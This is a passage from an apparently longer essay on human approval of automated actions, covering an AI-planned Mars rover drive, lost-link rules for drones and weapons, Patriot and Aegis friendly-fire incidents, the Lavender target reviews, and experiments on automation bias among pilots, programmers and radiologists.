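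A recheck also has to confirm that the target is the one the commander chose. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. At 10 m/s, a tank could be 12 km from where the aircraft saw it. If the drones only check for tanks in the area, they may find some and attack without anyone knowing whether they belong to the chosen formation. Just Security argues that letting the swarm search for single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original approval.

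### Driving on Mars

Radio signals take so long to reach Mars that nobody can approve a rover's movements one at a time. Mars is on average 225 million km from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from NASA JPL, which runs the rover. A signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far. Mars was farther away when Perseverance made its first AI-planned drives in December 2025. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance as 362 million km, which a signal takes about 20 minutes to travel each way.

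On 10 December the rover drove 246 m in two and a half hours. Stopping for approval every 10 m would have required about 25 approvals. At 40 minutes for each exchange, the signals alone would have taken nearly 17 hours, not counting review time on Earth.

People therefore review whole sequences, which is a form of plan approval. For 28 years, human planners have studied the terrain, drawn routes as waypoints usually no more than 100 m apart, and sent the approved plan to the rover. Between waypoints, Perseverance's navigation system steers around obstacles its cameras detect.

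Anthropic's AI model Claude did the planners' work for the drives on 8 and 10 December. It used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its draft, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also projected the rover's position along the route and checked for hazards. The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the drivers divided it more finely because their pictures from the ground showed the ripples more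 clearly than the images Claude had received. Perseverance then drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

NASA JPL describes the route as created without input from human planners and doesn't mention this change, which shows what human review added to the simulation. A simulator can test whether commands are valid and where they would take the rover, but only on the terrain in its data. The drivers improved the plan because they had seen something the planner hadn't. We can't tell from two successful drives how often drivers would catch a dangerous route, and neither account mentions one.

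The engineers did not need to hurry, since a parked rover is usually safe. They also had good reason to be careful, because an earlier rover, Spirit, had driven into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Nobody on Earth can stop a rover in time when a drive starts to go wrong, so reviewers have to find the problem before the commands are sent.

### When the link fails

A machine can't immediately detect that its link has failed, because the reviewer may simply not have sent anything. Designers often have the two ends exchange short signals at regular intervals and treat the link as lost when none has arrived for a set time. If that time is ten seconds, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 200 m before it reacts. A shorter limit would make the vehicle react to more brief interruptions.

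The machine can then hold, return, or continue within earlier approvals. Holding makes sense when nothing gets worse during the wait. A coding agent can leave a folder alone indefinitely, and a rover can stay parked. A car can stop, but not safely on a railway crossing, and an aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs low. Returning to base suits a small drone with enough battery and a clear route home, but a chemical plant halfway through a reaction can't go back to an earlier state.

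Continuing makes sense when a sudden change of plan would be more dangerous. Under US flight rules, a pilot who loses radio contact in cloud normally continues on the route that controllers last assigned, so controllers can predict where the aircraft will go and keep others out of its way. An automatic system needs the same predictability, so its operators should know before departure what it will do if the link fails. Any approval still in transit should expire. Otherwise the machine might hold safely for an hour and then carry out an old command when the link comes back.

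The choice is hardest with weapons, because an enemy may cut the link on purpose. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that most drones and ground robots fall or drift off course when jamming or terrain breaks the connection. This gives armies a strong reason to build drones that can continue without one. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could lose the connection and still pursue a target that an operator had already selected. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths if they lost the signal.

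An earlier approval covers pursuing the chosen target but not choosing a new one, a distinction that US policy once made explicitly. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, covered semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform, its designers had to ensure that after degraded or lost communications it would not select and engage any target that had not been "previously selected by an authorized human operator". It could still attack a target that an operator had chosen before the link failed.

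The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is less explicit than the one it replaced because it leaves that sentence out. It still defines a semi-autonomous weapon by the operator's selection of targets, with no exception for a broken link. It also states that a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group that an operator can select. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it would have to end the attack.

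A drone that began to choose its own targets whenever it lost contact would therefore count as an autonomous weapon under the 2023 text. Senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before use, unless it fell under one of a few exceptions, such as supervised defence against incoming attacks. The 2012 directive also let senior officials approve weapons outside its standard categories, so its clause on lost communications was never an absolute ban. The main loss is clarity, because a designer now has to work out from several definitions what used to be stated in one sentence.

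The directive's wording may change again. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security says the update should specify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets. That would help determine what the drones in its example may do when they find the tanks scattered.

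## How much time the reviewer has

A slow link is only one of the things that use up a reviewer's time. The machine has to notice a problem before it can ask for approval, and it needs time to act after the answer arrives. The reviewer gets what is left:

time for judgement = time until action is too late − detection − transmission − execution

Suppose the full disk from the first section will bring down the company's website in six hours. Compare that with a ship whose radar picks up a missile 24 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second. With made-up but plausible figures for the other steps, the budgets look like this:

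| | Deleting a folder | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until too late | 6 hours | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Detection | 10 minutes | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Transmission | 1 minute | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Execution | 9 minutes | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Left for judgement | 5 hours 40 minutes | 48 seconds | 8 seconds |

A developer reviewing an automated decision has time to phone the auditors, but a ship's crew deciding whether to intercept a missile has less than a minute. If the missile flies twice as fast, the crew has only a sixth as long to decide, because the missile arrives in half the time while the radar, the link and the interceptor take as long as before.

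Some systems leave the reviewer only seconds. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, that many close-in weapons, which defend against missiles at short range, take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. A reviewer who needed six seconds to decide would double that time. In January 2020 the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 missile system had about ten seconds to interpret their radar data before they shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. By the Iranian account, the operator had tried to get authorisation from superiors but could not reach them because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The crew was able to fire without that authorisation.

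### When too little time is left

One response is to approve decisions in advance, when there is more time to think. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system, has a setting under which it fires at any threat that meets preset parameters, with no further action by the crew. The crew can still halt the engagement. But whoever sets the parameters has to foresee every harmless object that might meet them.

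Another response is to count silence as consent, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The number of wrong commands this lets through depends on how many reviews people finish in time. For example, a reviewer might refuse half of all wrong commands when there is no deadline, but finish only 60% of reviews before the window closes. If silence counts as consent, the catch rate falls to 30%, because every command with an unfinished review goes through. If silence counts as refusal, the system stops 70% of the wrong commands but also drops 40% of the correct ones. The real catch rate with silence as consent is probably lower than 30%, since puzzling commands take longer to review and are more likely to be wrong. Nobody can tell from the log afterwards whether a silent reviewer agreed, was still thinking or was looking at another screen. Silence as consent therefore suits cases where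 inaction is more dangerous than a wrong command.

The last option is to drop approval altogether, as in the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

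A request for approval would be useless in a system that automatically pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground. The system waits until the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose, which leaves no time to ask the pilot. The pilot may also be unconscious, like the student who blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016 and whose aircraft recovered automatically. Pilots can override the system, but it doesn't wait for their approval. This is acceptable because an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, while failing to pull up when necessary kills the pilot. Air defence lacks this asymmetry because a missile fired at the wrong aircraft also kills people.

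### Too early or too late

Management by exception may save less time than it seems to. The person acts only when something goes wrong, but must first decide whether anything has. Dekker and Woods examined this by gathering four air traffic controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot around a picture of a future radar screen. In the imagined system, aircraft chose their own routes and controllers stepped in only when necessary. In the scenario, an aircraft that had just reported starting a climb lost its radio and its altitude reporting near two crossing streams of traffic.

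One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble". If every aircraft announced its manoeuvres beforehand, the messages would swamp a busy controller. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft could make things worse, because nobody knew what those behind would do. A general warning would have given pilots little information, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. One controller finally asked whether they had to do anything at all.

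Dekker and Woods call the timing of a controller's intervention a double bind. A controller who steps in early has thin evidence and must restrict many aircraft, because it isn't yet clear which ones are in danger. Waiting brings better evidence, but the controller then has to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft while the situation is already getting worse. An alarm has the same problem, because somebody has to set its threshold, which will usually trigger it too early or too late. Experience may not help much either, because a controller who intervenes early never finds out whether the trouble would have happened.

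The study used one small group and a system that didn't exist, so it can't show how often controllers would fail. But the participants had no time limit, so haste can't explain their difficulty. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their actions would interfere with the machine's corrections and often let faults escalate. They propose having the machine show how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the person can start looking into a problem before the alarm.

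### One person and several drones

An operator who supervises several machines has to divide the available time among them. If each drone needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds, four drones occupy the operator for two-thirds of the time and six occupy all of it. Even with two drones, requests can coincide, and the second then waits 20 seconds, which leaves less time to decide on it.

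An early experiment favoured requiring the operator's consent, despite this argument for letting the drones act unless the operator objects. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had 12 people control one, two or four simulated drones manually, by consent and by exception. The software's advice was always right for half of them and right 95% of the time for the others. Consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. The experiment had few participants and at most four drones, so the result may not hold for larger groups of drones, where the queue of requests would be longer.

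Cummings and Mitchell describe the trade-off behind such experiments. Routine tasks overload the operator's memory when time is short and there is too little automation, but too much automation can reduce the operator's skill and awareness of the situation, leaving them badly prepared to step in.

### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can operate by consent or by exception. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was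 unsuitable against aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to defend against ballistic missiles. These engagements are too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step. Patriot's apparent success gave the Army confidence in the automatic mode. According to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance had made it the default by 2002.

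### Three incidents in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. Their display had marked the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing faults. The Tornado's identification system, which should answer a coded radio query automatically, had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler query. Its main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery's crew had limited information about nearby air traffic. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

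The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which meant not using all the time they had.

In the second incident, Patriot did not fire. Bode and Watts report that on 25 March a battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot realised that a radar was targeting the aircraft and attacked the battery. According to the U.S. Army, the attack caused no deaths or injuries.

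After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered launchers into standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire without a second check. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot. This was an implementation conflict, since the system did more than the officer expected.

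Requiring approval might not have prevented these losses. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and an operator confirmed an engagement with a misidentified target. They don't specify which incidents, but the Tornado case fits, because the Patriot crew decided to launch.

### What the investigators found

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against enemy missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in that period. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would have reported about two false targets alongside the nine real ones. A large share of a very accurate system's alarms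 can therefore be false when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

The board concluded that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were a poor match for these conditions. Patriot's largely automatic procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack. The board was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises.

Hawley puts more of the blame on training and culture. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training, which was largely rote drills, did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track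 of other aircraft had weakened. Hawley concludes in a later account that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

The board recommended giving operators more control, but the time available limits how much they can have. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley thought the rule took Patriot out of the fight, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's identifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

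### The Navy's use of Aegis

Aegis has much the same modes as Patriot, but the Navy relies more on its crews. Kahn and colleagues describe several qualified sailors working to identify each target, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short, it tells crews to assume that a contact that doesn't reply correctly is an enemy.

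This approach has also failed. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian surface vessels, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, after its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. The first jet's crew ejected safely before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation, published in December 2025. The ship's identification system and data link had been failing for weeks, and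 the sailors on duty did not know the identification system was not working. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available.

The incident also shows how slow a human veto can be. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. by the Navy's clock. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

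These cases don't show which service's approach is safer, because that comparison would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system's crews had tracked and correctly spared.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In air defence, the reviewer's time depends on how soon the approaching object will arrive. When an army works through a list of targets, it can depend more on the length of the list. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an AI system that had reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. In the excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source says they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s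 AI-powered warfare* attributes the 20 seconds to intelligence officers, in the plural.

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

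Both accounts of the review could be true, because a directive describes what analysts must do and the officers described what they did. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts of the officers, who all spoke anonymously. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. The 20-second figure is an anonymous person's estimate of their own habits, not a measured average. It also doesn't show how many wrong names the officers rejected.

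Reviews of a long list become short because the hours add up. One analyst would need about 56 hours to review 10,000 names at 20 seconds each, and 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work, at half an hour each. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an Israeli intelligence source who said in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Unlike a missile crew, an army in this position can make more time for each decision by assigning more analysts or approving fewer strikes.

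## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong commands

Lack of time explains only some of the wrong commands that people approve. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, for example, did not use all the time it had. In experiments, people follow bad instructions from a machine even when the same screen shows reliable evidence that the instructions are wrong. Psychologists attribute much of this to automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output in place of other evidence.

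Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine although better evidence was available. Suppose a runaway log file has filled the developer's disk. The developer makes an omission error if the agent never mentions the log and they don't look for it. They make a commission error if they approve the deletion of "old_exports" despite having an unread email from the auditors asking for those files.

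Commission errors matter most for approval because every request recommends an action. The more often reviewers follow wrong recommendations, the lower their catch rate. Omission errors matter when a rule or an automated reviewer decides which commands reach a person, since that person may take the absence of a request as a sign that nothing is wrong. They also occur when a request leaves out one of the command's effects.

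### An aid that was right 94% of the time

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. Their main task was to use a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

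Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction at the other six, for example by wrongly reporting that a gauge was in the red zone. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always right. The other students had only the gauges and the map.

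| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid ignored all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. If the instructions had been requests for approval, the students would have caught about 35% of the wrong ones, although they could have spotted each mistake by glancing at the gauges or the map.

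The aid still improved their overall results, because it helped them respond to ordinary events they would otherwise have missed. But the students without it missed almost none of the six unannounced events. Skitka concludes that having the aid made the students less watchful, and that they were not just careless in general.

Simple overtrust does not explain this well. On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. They thought it failed about three times as often as it did, and they knew the gauges were always right, so they had good reason to check the gauges.

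Trust may still have had some influence. In Skitka's table of correlations, students made fewer errors if they thought the aid had failed more often, although the relationship is reversed in the accompanying text. The table's version is more plausible, but it doesn't establish that suspicion made students careful, because those who checked the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's failures and so rated it lower afterwards.

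### A fire alarm without a fire

Professional pilots made the same kind of error in an experiment published in 1998 by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and three colleagues. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. In flight, the engine-monitoring computer then gave a false fire warning.

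Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire after the flight, they said that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots shut down the engine without the evidence they knew they should have first, which went against the rule they endorsed. Acting on a doubtful alarm might still have been reasonable, because an airliner can fly with one engine off, whereas ignoring a real fire could destroy it.

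Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that some pilots in these simulations also "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. She calls this phantom memory. A reviewer's later account of an approval is therefore poor evidence of what they checked. Someone who sincerely recalls looking at the list of files may only have expected it to be in order.

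The fire experiment had no group of pilots flying without the computer, so it can't show how many would have shut down the engine anyway. An earlier simulator study, mentioned by Aviation Today, compared crews whose equipment sensed problems automatically with pilots using paper checklists. In the first group, 75% shut down an engine, but only 25% did in the second.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

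A person who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the other evidence, or may have seen it and given it too little weight. A designer can address the first problem by putting the evidence in front of the person, but showing more evidence will do little good if the person already discounts it.

Skitka tested this with three written scenarios that each stated the conflict openly. In the first, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane after hearing a loud bang. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down. The choices varied in how often the computer and the gauges were said to be right, and in whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

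The students showed no general preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most of them followed it, and when both were equally reliable, they split about evenly. Individually, many students leaned moderately towards one source or the other.

The other two scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, also produced averages close to zero. Skitka infers that people in the flight simulation had failed to check the gauges, rather than reading them and discounting what they read. This suggests that people will use contrary evidence once they notice it, which is encouraging for anyone who designs approval requests.

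The inference is limited, though, because the scenarios removed everything that competes for a reviewer's attention, including the joystick, and gave exact reliability figures, which real reviewers seldom have. Students in the scenarios weighed a conflict sensibly when somebody pointed it out, but this doesn't show where the students in the simulation looked.

The car and reactor scenarios also revealed a different bias, towards action. In both, one source recommended acting (stopping the car or shutting down the reactor) and the other implied that nothing was wrong. In the reactor scenario, students followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, but in only about 31% when it reported no problem and the gauges pointed to a shutdown. They favoured action most strongly when inaction could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, the preference for stopping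 disappeared when the driver was in a dangerous neighbourhood.

An approval request nearly always proposes an action, so this bias could favour approval even when the reviewer doesn't particularly trust machines. But in both scenarios the action was also the cautious choice. An equally cautious reviewer might refuse to delete a folder, because deleting it is the riskier choice. The bias is therefore most worrying when a command looks like a precaution, such as shutting down a server that may be under attack.

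### How confident programmers missed defects

Programmers reviewing an AI agent's work also fail mostly because they don't look in the right place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the program, and the participant could read, run or change it, or ask questions, before handing it over. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The researchers had told everyone that those checks covered only basic functions.

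One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example or a test with a cancelled charge did not necessarily reveal the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results:

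| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Only five failures involved misreading evidence the participant had. This fits Skitka's conclusion, although most of these people did check something. One explained that when the supplied checks and some test cases had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct".

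Participants were, on average, almost as confident after failing to fix a silent defect as after fixing one. After failing, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

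After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had really performed. In the next three, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the task's actual requirements, and they interpreted the results better. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

These participants were reviewing finished code, not a pending command, and several saw little at stake. The results also depend on which defects the researchers planted, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. People may accept any tidy work that has passed a test, and the experiment can't show how much of the problem was specific to machines because nobody reviewed the same code presented as a human colleague's work.

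### Attention and its rivals

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. A person supervising a machine usually has other tasks, and if the machine is reliable, it makes sense to watch it less and attend to them. Because the machine is usually right, skipping a check rarely has bad consequences, so the person skips more checks. When the machine does make a mistake, the person either doesn't look at the contrary evidence or looks at it without taking it in. After a visible failure, the person pays more attention to the machine for a while.

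Aviation Today's account of Skitka's work lists several other explanations. People may follow a machine to save mental effort, or because they see it as an authority that knows better than they do. They may also feel less responsible for a task they share with it, just as people tend to put in less effort in a group than alone. These explanations make different predictions, but they can all be partly true, because the attention explanation describes how a reviewer misses the evidence, while the others suggest why the reviewer stopped paying attention.

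If attention is the main cause, errors should increase when other tasks compete for it and decrease when the contrary evidence is impossible to overlook. In experiments that Parasuraman and other colleagues published in 1993, people often missed failures in an automated monitoring system when they had other tasks to do, but seldom when watching the system was their only job. The second effect appeared in Skitka's scenarios, where the apparent bias vanished when the text described the conflict.

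The programmers' results also fit the attention account. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the supplied checks had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. One success may have been enough to relax them again, but the second figure comes from only six people, so further research would need to confirm the effect.

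The evidence for saved effort is mixed. In Skitka's simulation, students with the aid found the work just as difficult as those without it, reported trying just as hard and did no better with the joystick. If the aid saved them effort, they didn't notice it or use it on the main task. In other settings, people knowingly save effort. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they deliberately checked less when they were in a hurry or the work was unimportant. One called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Mosier cites a 2007 experiment in which pilots under time pressure searched less thoroughly and diagnosed faults less accurately.

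If people deferred to the machine as an authority, they would side with it even when they could see contrary evidence, and they would follow it more readily than a person. Skitka's scenarios contradict the first prediction. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, tested the second with 295 people who judged whether photographs of faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with advice, attributed to an AI system for some participants and to humans for the others. Participants agreed with the advice on an average of 48.4 of 80 faces when it was attributed to AI and 46.9 when it was attributed to humans, a difference that could easily be chance.

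There is some evidence that diffused responsibility leads people to make these errors, but it is only correlational. Students in Skitka's simulation who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was strongest for wrong instructions (0.66). In the fire experiments, pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make some pilots feel accountable made no significant difference. People who relied on the aid may also have described it afterwards as sharing the responsibility, whatever their reason for relying on it.

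Attention therefore explains the simulator results better than the rival explanations do, particularly where one clear reading would settle the matter. It is a less complete explanation when the evidence is hard to interpret, as it often is in medicine. A radiologist who receives a wrong suggestion about a scan is looking at the scan, but the suggestion can still influence what the radiologist thinks it shows.

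Approval requests include both situations. Checking whether a folder has a backup is like reading a gauge, so the main problem is getting the developer to look. Judging whether a change to a program is the right fix for a fault is more like interpreting a scan, because a developer can read every line and still be swayed by the agent's claim that the change is correct.

### How much expertise protects

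Expertise should help most when the evidence is hard to interpret. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. A purported AI system suggested a category for each image, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, reports that radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when they received correct suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for the most experienced, who were still wrong more often than right. The drop includes the help radiologists got from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones.

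Experience had a stronger protective effect in a study of brain scans, though the study had only nine readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how they rated scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 of 30 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

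The imaging review also describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Attention to a gauge can't explain this. The finding suggests that a warning about the system does not help a doctor identify which suggestions to reject. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A second opinion would be most useful in those cases, but people are also least able to tell whether it is right.

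In randomised trials, wrong advice from AI has also misled doctors. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing some of the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this effect. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in how AI works.

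Most of these studies used prepared cases, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin also report figures from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes, which implies that the clinicians left out about 42%. A later trial of similar use in 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators linked no serious harm to the system. Accepting a bad recommendation therefore did not usually lead to measurable injury, though the trial may have been too short to detect some harms.

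Beginner programmers fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners were also about as confident as the others, so a company could not rely on them to ask for help when a review was too hard for them.

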